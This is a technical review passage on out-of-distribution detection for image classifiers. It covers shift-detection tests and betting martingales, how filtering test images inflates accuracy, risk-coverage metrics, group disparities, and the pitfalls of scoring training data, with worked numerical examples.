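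Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term of the loss increases with the information the features hold about the image $x$, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the loss for information about the label $y$. Suppose the features hold 3 bits about the class and 2 bits about the domain, and $\beta = 2$. The loss is 5 - 6 = -1. Dropping the domain information lowers it to 3 - 6 = -3, because every training image has the same domain and those 2 bits don't help predict the label. The features that minimise this loss therefore contain nothing about the domain, which Yang and colleagues call domain feature collapse.

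Real training compresses less than the theorem assumes, but classifiers show part of the effect. When a colon-tissue classifier's MSP threshold was set to catch 95% of MNIST digits, it wrongly flagged 38% of normal tissue images. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of texture images, it wrongly flagged 96% of the normal tissue images.

The poor detection is partly due to the score, though. Mahalanobis distance on the same classifier wrongly flagged only 28% and 13%, so the features must still contain domain information that MSP doesn't use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly, and that poor detection could come from using the information badly.

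Their remedy is to use two sets of features. A filter first measures each image's nearest-neighbour distance in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and flags images further away than 99% of the training images. A second detector then looks for new classes using the classifier's own features. The table gives average FPR95 over ten data sets, again as the share of normal images wrongly flagged:

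| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62% | 39% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's features | 64% | 26% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 80% | 1% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64% | 2.5% |

The general-purpose features are excellent at detecting other domains but worse at detecting new classes. The two-stage detector keeps most of the performance on both tasks, but it works less well if the training set contains outliers. In a collection of rock photographs, outliers such as a marble countertop loosened the filter's threshold, and FPR95 for other domains was 53%.

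Fashion-MNIST was one of the ten data sets, and MNIST is just as narrow, so a digit classifier could well have the same problem. CIFAR-10 is more varied, and Yang and colleagues count it as a multi-domain set, where they expect little collapse. They did not test graded deformations. A filter of this kind might distinguish a failing camera from an unfamiliar object, so an operator could respond differently to each. But any noisy photograph that passed the filter would still reach the second detector, where noise could make a known class look new.

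## How many images does it take to notice a mild deformation?

A detector that judges one image at a time will miss most mild deformations, because clean images differ in score by more than the deformation adds. But if a camera lens slowly fogs over, the fog affects every image the camera takes. Averaging the scores of many images cancels most of the ordinary variation between them and leaves the change caused by the fog.

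### A shift of 0.2 standard deviations

Suppose the OOD scores of clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a deformation raises every score by 0.2. The difference between a deformed and a clean score then has mean 0.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 56\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. A threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch only 7% of the deformed ones.

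The average of $n$ scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the average exceeds $1.645/\sqrt{n}$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm when the images really are deformed, the shift has to exceed that threshold by a further $0.842/\sqrt{n}$. This gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 155.$$

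Halving the shift quadruples the number of images needed, to 619. On Kozyra and Reinert's network, MSP had an AUROC of 53.2% for brightness. If the MSP scores of the original and altered images followed bell curves of equal width, detecting the change would take about 480 images.

The share of deformed images matters just as much. If the deformation affects only one image in ten, the average moves by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the test needs about 15,500 images.

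These figures assume that we know the distribution of clean scores exactly. In practice we estimate it from $m$ clean images, so $1/n + 1/m$ replaces $1/n$. With 1,000 clean images, the test needs 183 new images instead of 155. With 50 clean images, power can't exceed 41% however many new images we test, because adding new images doesn't reduce the error in the clean average.

### Testing whole batches

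Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, and a deformation may change their spread without moving the average. A two-sample test checks more generally whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports the foundational comparison of such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with batches of 10 to 10,000 test images.

Two-sample tests lose power when each item consists of thousands of numbers, so the method starts by reducing each image to a short list. Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including autoencoder codes and the ten softmax probabilities of a ResNet-18 classifier. They then compared the new batch with held-out clean images, often using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For one number per image, its statistic is

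$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|,$$

where $F_p(z)$ and $F_q(z)$ are the shares of clean and new images with values up to $z$. If 60% of clean images but only 45% of new ones have a "cat" probability below 0.01, then $Z$ is at least 0.15. Ten probabilities mean ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm, so the batch counts as shifted only if one of the tests is significant at the 0.5% level.

Testing the softmax probabilities one by one worked best overall, detecting 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. The best alternative at 1,000 images, a joint test on the codes of an untrained autoencoder, detected 61%. Training a new classifier to tell the two batches apart detected only 21% with 100 images. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) improves on the classifier approach. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, swirl or noise, its tests had more power than the standard version at every strength,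 even when the classifier was weak.

These are the detection rates for the softmax method, averaged over both data sets:

| Images in the batch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium shifts | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of images affected | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
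| All images affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The top three rows mix different shares of affected images, and the bottom three mix different strengths. The "small" row also mixes easy and nearly impossible cases. In that row, the test detected slight rotation, shifting and zooming 30% of the time with 100 images and 93% with 10,000, but it detected Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 only 10% of the time with 10,000 images. If that standard deviation is on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, nobody could see the noise. The test still detected noise ten times as strong, about equal to CIFAR-10-C's level 1, only 37% of the time.

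### Checking after every image without extra false alarms

A batch test requires choosing the batch size in advance, but an operator usually wants to know as soon as a camera goes wrong. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, testing 20 separate batches of clean images gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Testing by betting avoids this. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each image arrives, she bets on how its score will compare with the scores of clean images. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, and she can't lose more than she has. The monitor raises an alarm if her money ever reaches 20 units.

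The chance of her wealth reaching 20 without a shift is at most 5%, however long she plays. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching 20 and finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that she entered with 1. Her running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. The 5% limit covers the whole game, so the operator can check the total after every image.

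It is hard to set fair odds from a limited set of clean images. Standard conformal test martingales add each new image to the reference set. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) points out that deformed images then enter the reference set, and later ones start to look normal. Keeping the clean set fixed avoids this, but if its scores happen to run low, new clean images will keep scoring high against it, and the test's betting wealth can grow large without any shift.

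Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the odds exactly. The scores of $n$ clean images divide the scale into $n+1$ slots, and each new score falls into one of them. If nothing has changed, the chance that image $t$ falls into slot $j$ is

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new images in that slot. With three clean images there are four slots, and the first new image has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top slot, the next image has a 2/5 chance of landing there and a 1/5 chance for each of the others, since the first result suggests that the top slot is wide.

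The gambler's payoff is the new image's position minus its expected position. If the four slots count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the expected position of the second image is 0.6. If she stakes half her money on a high score, the top slot multiplies her money by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, the bottom slot multiplies it by 0.7, and the expected multiplier is exactly 1. She adjusts the size and direction of her bets as results come in. If deformation keeps pushing scores upwards, her money tends to grow, but her average gain shrinks over time because each high score raises the expected position of the next image.

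### Delay on CIFAR-10-C

Kuang and Xia tested this on CIFAR-10-C with the entropy of a ResNet-20's predictions as the score. They used 20, 30 or 50 clean images for calibration, followed by a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones. This table gives the number of corrupted images needed to reach 80% detection at level 5, over 15 corruptions and ten random splits of the images:

| Method | 20 clean images | 30 clean images | 50 clean images |
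|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and Xia, betting on direction | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Kuang and Xia, direction and spread | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference set | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Shaer and colleagues | Over 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

Shaer and colleagues also keep the clean set fixed, but they protect against its errors by reducing the payoff of every bet. With the settings in this test and 20 clean images, the reduction is so large that the gambler makes money only if new images have an average position above about 0.80 or below 0.20. The average position is an estimate of AUROC, so the entropy score would need an AUROC of roughly 80%. With 1,000 clean images, 54% would be enough. They recommend their method for clean sets of about 500 or more.

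Betting only on direction fails when scores spread out evenly both ways. In simulations, it detected almost none of these shifts within 1,000 observations, while the version that splits its bets between direction and spread detected nearly all of them. The split version seems worth a few extra images, because a corruption could make a classifier less certain about some photographs and more certain about others.

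The 80% figure pools all the corruptions, so a method could reach it while missing three of the 15 completely.

Kuang and Xia tested all five severity levels but report numerical delays only for level 5, showing the milder levels as detection curves. Their theory allows a rough estimate for level 1, since the number of images needed is approximately proportional to $1/(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)^2$. If AUROC were 75% at level 5 and 56% at level 1, the delay would be about 17 times as long at level 1, or roughly 350 images instead of 20. These values seem realistic because Ni and colleagues measured a fall in AUPR from 75% to 56% for an ordinary network.

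Even 350 new images would help only with a larger clean set. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on the power of any test whose false-alarm guarantee holds for every possible score distribution. For bell-curve scores, it matches the limit in the worked example. If scores shift by 0.2 standard deviations, no such test can detect the shift more than 41% of the time with 50 clean images, or 23% with 20. This holds even with an unlimited stream of new images, which would determine the distribution of new scores exactly but add no information about the clean ones. Detecting the shift 80% of the time takes at least 155 clean images, so for mild deformation the size of the clean set can matter more than the number of new images.

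The 5% guarantee is also an average over possible clean sets. An operator with an unrepresentative set of 20 images could face a much higher risk of false alarms. Kuang and Xia show that this is unavoidable, because a test that kept the false alarm rate within 5% for every clean set and every distribution would detect any shift at most 5% of the time.

### When the lens fogs after a month

In the CIFAR-10-C test, the corruption was present from the start of the stream. A real camera usually works properly for a while before it fails, and during that time the gambler learns to bet cautiously and may lose money. In Kuang and Xia's simulations with 1,000 clean observations, a shift of two standard deviations took 11 observations to detect when it came immediately and 113 when it came after about 4,000 normal ones.

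In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) reduce this delay for the taxed version of the game. They divide the initial money among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. On level 5 corruptions of ImageNet, after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the waiting time, and they prove that no method with the same kind of guarantee can avoid this.

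### What an alarm leaves open

A batch alarm doesn't identify which images are deformed, so filtering individual images is a separate task. In the worked example, 155 images are enough for a fairly reliable alarm, but given one clean and one deformed image, the score picks out the deformed one only 56% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues could at best show users the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the new batch, as examples of what had changed.

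A change in the mix of classes can also cause an alarm. Suppose cats score one standard deviation higher than other CIFAR-10 images because they are harder to classify. If their share of the stream rises from 10% to 30%, the average score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the worked example, even though every photograph is clean. *Failing Loudly* created this kind of shift by removing images of one class, and the softmax method detected it in 70% of tests with 10,000 images.

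Combining several measures can help separate the two causes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) compares changes in a model's outputs with changes in its features, which respond to different kinds of shift. In 89% of tests on average, its method correctly identified changes in how the images were acquired. Most tests used 500 images.

With enough images, a test can flag differences that hardly matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the original MNIST training and test sets differ significantly. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this had no worrying effect on the classifier. A test can therefore flag even the unmodified test digits, which researchers treat as in-distribution.

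In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent alarms over mild corruption on CIFAR-10-C. When they brightened fewer than half of the photographs, at severity level 1, a standard martingale quickly raised an alarm. Their version adapts to mild changes by giving more weight to clean reference images that resemble the new ones. It stayed below the alarm threshold at levels 1 and 3, and raised an alarm at level 5, when 70% of the images were corrupted. But it uses the correct labels of the new images, which often arrive late or never.

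Some operators may still want these alarms because even a harmless shift can signal that conditions have changed, as *MAGDiff* (2023) points out. But the absence of an alarm doesn't mean that the classifier is safe. In simulations with a changed class mix, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

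All these sample sizes also assume independent images. Successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so 155 of them may carry little more information than one, and an unusual scene that stays in view could look like a lasting shift.

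## What does accuracy after filtering the test images show?

A filter scores each image separately, discards those that are too abnormal, and passes the rest to a classifier. The classifier is usually more accurate on the remaining images, but the cause of the gain is easy to misinterpret.

### SAGE as a filter

Schreyer and colleagues used SAGE, which gives abnormal images low scores, to filter the input of two ready-made networks that they left unchanged. They removed images scoring below a threshold, which they raised in five steps from 0.01 to 0.2. On deformed MNIST digits, the F1 score of a ResNet18 rose from 0.76 to 0.90 at a threshold of 0.05. On deformed CIFAR-10 photographs, the average precision of a ResNet34 rose from 0.44 to 0.86 at a threshold of 0.2.

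The text reports the digit results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number. However, the methods for this experiment describe only average precision, computed by treating each of an image's ten class probabilities as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Both measures tend to rise with the share of images classified correctly, but neither equals it exactly.

These gains are hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of images that the filter keeps. Schreyer and colleagues plot coverage for each deformation, but the only figure they state in the text is for the MNIST training digits, of which a threshold of 0.1 keeps 93.7%. Their other results put rough limits on coverage for the deformed digits. These digits have a mean score of 0.075 and no score can be negative, so at most 37.5% of them can score 0.2 or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 0.075.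 Most deformed digits score at or near zero, so even the 0.05 threshold probably discards more than half of them.

The filter also discards clean images. A threshold of 0.2 would remove 14% of the training images if SAGE's three measures were independent, and 20% if they ranked all images identically. Schreyer later applied SAGE to photographs of skin lesions, where this threshold removed 16% of the training images.

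### Higher accuracy with the same predictions

Suppose a test set has 1,000 mildly deformed images, which a classifier gets right 95% of the time, and 1,000 severely deformed ones, which it gets right 40% of the time. A filter keeps 960 of the mild images and 200 of the severe ones:

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
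| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Images kept | 960 | 200 | 1,160 |
| Correct | 912 | 80 | 992 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | 85.5% |

Accuracy rises by 18 points after filtering, although the classifier's prediction for each image is unchanged. The gain comes entirely from the larger share of mildly deformed images, which make up half of the original set and 83% of the filtered one. The filter removes 482 misclassified images and 358 correctly classified ones.

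The filtered accuracy depends on the mix of mild and severe images. With 200 mild images and 1,800 severe ones, the same filter would keep 192 of the mild and 360 of the severe, and the accuracy on those would be 59%. The filtered accuracy of 85.5% therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier generalises to deformed images. To generalise better, the classifier would have to get images right that it used to get wrong. Schreyer and colleagues write that filtering "improves generalization", but the abstract of Schreyer's thesis describes the mechanism more exactly, as "removing out-of-distribution examples from evaluation".

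The simplest remedy is to report accuracy and coverage separately for each deformation and severity level. In the table above, this would show that accuracy within each group hadn't changed.

### Risk-coverage curves

Letting a classifier decline to answer is called selective classification. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the filter keeps image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the average of $g$, and the selective risk as

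$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]},$$

which is the error rate among the images kept. The filter in the example has a coverage of 58% and a selective risk of 14.5%.

A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. We sort the test images from most to least trusted, then compute the error rate, or risk, among the first image, the first two, and so on. Suppose the classifier's answers on five sorted images are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The risk is 0% for the first image and for the first two, then 33%, 25%, and 40% at full coverage.

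The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these risks, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. Lower is better, and here it is 20%. Discarding images at random would leave the expected risk at 40% at every coverage, so the expected AURC would also be 40%. A perfect ordering, with both errors last, would give 13%.

AURC is very sensitive to confident mistakes. If the order were wrong, right, right, right, wrong, AURC would be 50%, which is worse than random. But a right answer ranks above a wrong one in three of the six possible pairs, exactly as often as chance would give. The first image causes the difference because it counts in all five averages. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead divides the accepted errors by the number of *all* images, kept or not. The area under that curve depends only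 on the accuracy $a$ and on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

In the second ordering, $a$ is 0.6 and AUROC is 50%, so AUGRC is 0.20, the same as for random removal. The first ordering gives 0.12.

Tied scores also need care. SAGE gives many deformed digits a score of exactly zero, so no threshold can keep some of those digits and discard the others. Jaeger and colleagues found that one existing program for AURC treated each tied image as a separate step, so part of the curve depended on the arbitrary order of the files. Another program let the risk drop to zero beyond the strictest threshold, which favoured scores with many ties at the trusted end. Jaeger and colleagues' version takes one step per distinct score and holds the last risk constant down to zero coverage.

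Users often care about a single point on the curve, such as the highest coverage that keeps errors below 5%. Choosing this point on the same images used to report accuracy overstates the result. If a strict threshold leaves 50 images and the true accuracy is 85%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about five points, and the threshold that looks best among several will often be one whose measured accuracy is high by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports coverage at a range of target risks and checks on held-out data that the actual risk stays within each target. For deformed images, the held-out data should also include new deformations, following the OD-test procedure.

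Schreyer and colleagues plot results for all their thresholds, which is better than showing only the best one. But they highlight 0.05 for digits and 0.2 for photographs without giving a rule for choosing a threshold for a new data set.

### Would plain confidence do as well?

The ResNet18 already produces an MSP for every digit without extra computation. The natural test of SAGE is whether filtering by it gives higher accuracy than filtering by this MSP when both keep the same number of images. Schreyer and colleagues instead compared SAGE with its three components, one of which is the confidence of SAGE's small built-in classifier. SAGE gave higher accuracy than any of the three.

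That comparison used the same threshold for each score, which doesn't keep the same share of images. A threshold of 0.1 on a single exceedance probability removes 10% of the training digits by construction, while a threshold of 0.1 on the SAGE score removes 6.3%. On deformed digits, SAGE could instead remove more, because a zero on any one measure makes the whole SAGE score zero. If so, that alone could explain some of its higher accuracy. The test set also contained an extra group of digits with unnormalised pixel values, which Schreyer and colleagues added to show that classifier confidence can be too high. This is a fair way to illustrate a weakness, but it biases the comparison against confidence.

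Filtering also improved accuracy on clean images, including those the ResNets had trained on. These images were not deformed, so the filter must have been removing ones that are hard to classify. SAGE's confidence measure does this directly, since a sloppy 4 that could be a 9 gets a low probability. The other two measures probably contribute. In SAGE's two-number code for MNIST, the regions between the digit clusters have low confidence, and reconstruction errors are among the highest near the centre of the plot. A gain on deformed images is therefore not evidence that the filter detects deformation. Running the filter on clean images shows how much accuracy improves from removing hard ones, and comparing the filter with confidence alone at equal coverage shows whether its other measures are useful.

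Removing difficult images before the test can also inflate accuracy. Schreyer and colleagues report removing flipped 2s and 5s, which they show separately in a supplement. These digits make up about 5% of the deformed set, and a filter will tend to keep them, leaving the classifier to misread them. Suppose a filter kept 40% of the other deformed digits, and the classifier read 90% of those correctly. If the flipped 2s and 5s were added back, and all were kept and misread, accuracy would fall to about 80%. A document scanner that feeds some pages in upside down would produce this kind of error, so a test of a filter should report accuracy both with and without the flipped digits.

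### When does a second score help?

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a second score can improve on softmax confidence. Their score measures whether a prediction survives small changes to the image. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it slightly or compressing it as a JPEG. If $S$ is the share of altered copies that keep the original prediction, and $D$ is the average change in the top probability, the consistency score is

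$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D).$$

If five of the six copies keep the prediction and the top probability changes by 0.1 on average, $C$ is 0.87.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than MSP at separating right answers from wrong ones. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 90.4%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. For networks with fixed ImageNet features, tested on four data sets, it averaged 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

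Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The prediction can change only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

If the two largest logits are 5 and 3, the margin is 2. The smallest change that makes them equal lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. The length of this change is $\sqrt{2}$, which equals the limit.

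Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the margin, which the classifier already provides, and on how far the logits move. The second score can add information only if the logits of wrongly classified images move further than those of correctly classified images *with the same clean logits*. On clean data, the size of the movement barely predicted errors among images with similar margins (AUROC 51.5%).

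On CIFAR-10-C's four noise corruptions, however, consistency had an AUROC 5 to 11 points higher than the margin's. Under blur it was about 4 points lower. The classifiers were most overconfident under noise, with an average confidence 38 points above their accuracy. Checking whether a slight blur changed the prediction worked especially well, with an AUROC of 87.8% on noisy images compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes probably depended on that noise.

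But users rarely know which corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh fitted a model that combined consistency with confidence, and measured how much better it detected errors on noisy images than confidence did alone:

| Images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 13 points |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 6.7 points |
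| Only corruptions other than noise | 0.2 points |
| Clean images | 0.9 points |

With blur held out instead, adding consistency lowered AUROC by 4.6 points. The consistency score helped mainly with kinds of damage that the combined model had already seen with correct labels.

The same question applies to SAGE, though its distance and reconstruction measures are not consistency scores and could behave differently. They add to what classifier confidence predicts about errors only if, among images with the same confidence, the misclassified ones lie further from the training data or reconstruct worse. Nobody has reported this test for SAGE. It would be easy to run on CIFAR-10-C by leaving out one family of corruptions at a time.

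Another use of altered copies, which takes less compute, did improve on MSP for clean images. Kalita and Singh averaged the classifier's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies, which raised AUROC on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks from 92.0% to 93.9%. The average doesn't measure disagreement, and it probably works because it estimates the class probabilities better.

### Unequal effects on groups

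A filter can raise overall accuracy while making a classifier less accurate on some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence filters on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Overall accuracy always rose as the filter kept a smaller share of the examples. In a sentence-comparison task, halving that share raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the filter became stricter.

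Jones and colleagues explain the fall with a signed measure of confidence, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The filter removes values near zero and leaves the two tails. Suppose the values for one group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84% of the group. If the filter removes everything between -1 and 1, accuracy rises to 96%. For a second group with mean -0.25 and the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because more confident mistakes remain than confident right answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

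Severely deformed images could easily be such a group. The table of mild and severe images is based on the assumption that accuracy on the severe ones stays at 40% after filtering, but a filter that uses an overconfident classifier's own probabilities could lower it.

Filtering can also keep a much larger share of some groups of images than of others. In Schreyer's study of skin lesions, SAGE was trained on one standard collection. A threshold of 0.2 kept 87% of that collection's test images but only 8% of a collection chosen for its diversity. A ruler in the image lowered the average SAGE score by 39% for patients with light skin and by 75% for those with dark skin, possibly because a brightly lit ruler stands out more against darker skin. After filtering, a separate classifier's accuracy rose by 19.6% on the two cancers in SAGE's training set and fell by 3.6% on four that were not in it.

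However, the filter improved cancer detection for all skin types, and most for the darkest. A filter can keep few images from a group and still raise accuracy on those it keeps, so both coverage and accuracy need reporting for every group. For CIFAR-10, this means at least every class and every deformation.

Jones and colleagues got better results by changing the classifier instead of the filter. They trained it to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy more similar across groups before filtering. Stricter filters then improved accuracy on the worst groups as well. However, this training method needs group labels for the training data.

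### Passing rejected images to someone else

The case for filtering is much stronger when the rejected images go to a person or a better model, which can correct some of the wrong answers. In the example above, the classifier was right on 358 of the 840 images that the filter removed, or 43%. A reviewer that is right more often than that on those images will raise overall accuracy. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the number of correct answers rises from 1,350 to 1,748, or 87.4% of all 2,000 images.

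Whether it is worth the effort depends on the cost of a review. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use a standard rule in which an accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to reject an image whenever its chance of error is greater than $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.3$, the 2,000 images cost:

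| Policy | Errors accepted | Images rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 2,000 | 600 |
| The filter in the example | 168 | 840 | 420 |
| Accept mild images, reject severe ones | 50 | 1,000 | 350 |

Filtering is better than reviewing every image or none if one review counts as between about 0.14 and 0.57 of an error. Below that range, it is better to review every image, and above it, to review none and accept the errors.

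This rule also gives a reason to measure distance from the training data as well as confidence. Kotelevskii and colleagues estimate the chance of error from the labels of nearby training images, then add a term for the uncertainty in that estimate:

$$U(x) = 1 - \max_c \hat{p}_c(x) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\hat{\tau}(x).$$

Here $\hat{p}_c$ is the estimated probability of class $c$, and $\hat{\tau}$ grows where training images are sparse. An image can therefore score high because it lies between two classes or because it is unlike the training images. Both terms, unlike a SAGE score, are in units of error probability, so a user can compare their sum with the cost of a review.

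A blurred photograph may be easy for a person to classify and hard for a network, but severe noise can make an image unreadable for both. Sending such an image to a reviewer takes up their time without producing a correct answer, and the only useful response may be to take the picture again.

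## What goes wrong when the scores are used to clean training data?

Cleaning training data changes what the classifier learns, whereas filtering test images changes which images count towards its accuracy. The only way to find out whether cleaning helps is therefore to train a new classifier on the cleaned set.

Schreyer and colleagues did not retrain their ready-made ResNets after SAGE removed images from the training set. The networks were more accurate on the training images that SAGE kept, but they had already trained on the full set, so the gain does not show how a network trained without the removed images would perform.

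They also suggest the opposite use, showing low-scoring training images to the network more often, but did not test it. Both uses are reasonable because a low score can mean a spoiled image or a rare and useful one.

### Scoring images the detector has trained on

A classifier learns the given labels of nearly all its training images, even the odd ones. The ResNet-34 in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues, 2023) added 50 pictures from classes outside CIFAR-10 to the CIFAR-10 training set and gave each a random CIFAR-10 label. After 50 epochs, the network had learned the random label for 40 of them. A cleaning filter should catch such pictures, but one based on this network's confidence would probably miss most of them.

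Feature distances have the same problem. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a network's answer on a training image depends on having trained on that image:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ in training set}] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

An image's memorization value is the difference between how often networks classify it correctly when they trained on it and when they didn't. If those rates are 100% and 20%, the value is 0.8. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, and found 18,099 images with values above 0.25. When they took features from one network that had trained on every image, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets, only 38 images had values above 0.25. The features already placed unusual images close to others with the same label,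 so a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score that uses them will underestimate how unusual a training image is.

SAGE seems to have little of this bias on average, since its mean scores for training and test digits were almost the same. But the few strange digits that data cleaning needs to find have little effect on a mean over 60,000 digits, so their scores could still be biased.

The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which scores each image with a network that was not trained on it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues split the training set into four parts, trained on three, scored the fourth, and repeated this until every image had a score.

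### Deformed images already in the training set

Cross-fitting doesn't help if the training set contains many deformed images, because each part then contains some of them. Suppose 10% of the training images are noisy and all score higher than the clean ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training set will fall in the middle of the noisy group, so half of them pass.

Training on deformed images also changes the scores, because the model learns to treat them as normal, as it does with augmented copies. Very few deformed images can make nearest-neighbour distance unreliable. SAGE averages the distance to 100 neighbours, so about a hundred similar deformed digits among 60,000 could be enough to make one another look normal.

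Filtering the training data first can help a detector if the contamination is heavy. *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC* (2023) fitted outlier detectors to image sets with known shares of outliers, with and without a filtering step. With 40% outliers, filtering improved both results for the LUNAR detector by about 14%. With 10% outliers, one result improved by 3.2% and the other got worse by 2.9%.

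Removing images from a detector's reference set is also safer than removing them from a classifier's training set, because the classifier's training data stays the same. When *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* fitted its detectors without the 127 misclassified images, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and precision stayed at 0.68.

### Rare images that look like outliers

Photo collections have a long tail of valid but unusual images, such as a bird seen from below. If the training set has only one such picture, it will look like an outlier by almost any score, but it may be the only one that helps the network recognise similar birds.

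Feldman and Zhang found evidence of this in CIFAR-100. They looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image, where training on the first made networks at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the second correctly. They found 1,015 pairs, so the training images in them make up at most 2% of the training set. Retraining without those images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72% to 45% on the 888 test images in the pairs.

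This probably overstates how much accuracy an ordinary cleaning filter would lose. Feldman and Zhang chose the images because they helped with the test set, and some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Their ImageNet experiment is a fairer comparison because they removed every image with a memorization value of at least 0.3, whether or not it helped with the test set. Removing these images, about 32% of the training set, lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorized images included outliers and wrong labels as well as rare examples, but as a group they still contributed more to accuracy than average.

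MNIST had only 35 such pairs. Its digits vary less and each class has thousands of examples, so deleting rare digits should hurt accuracy on clean digits less.

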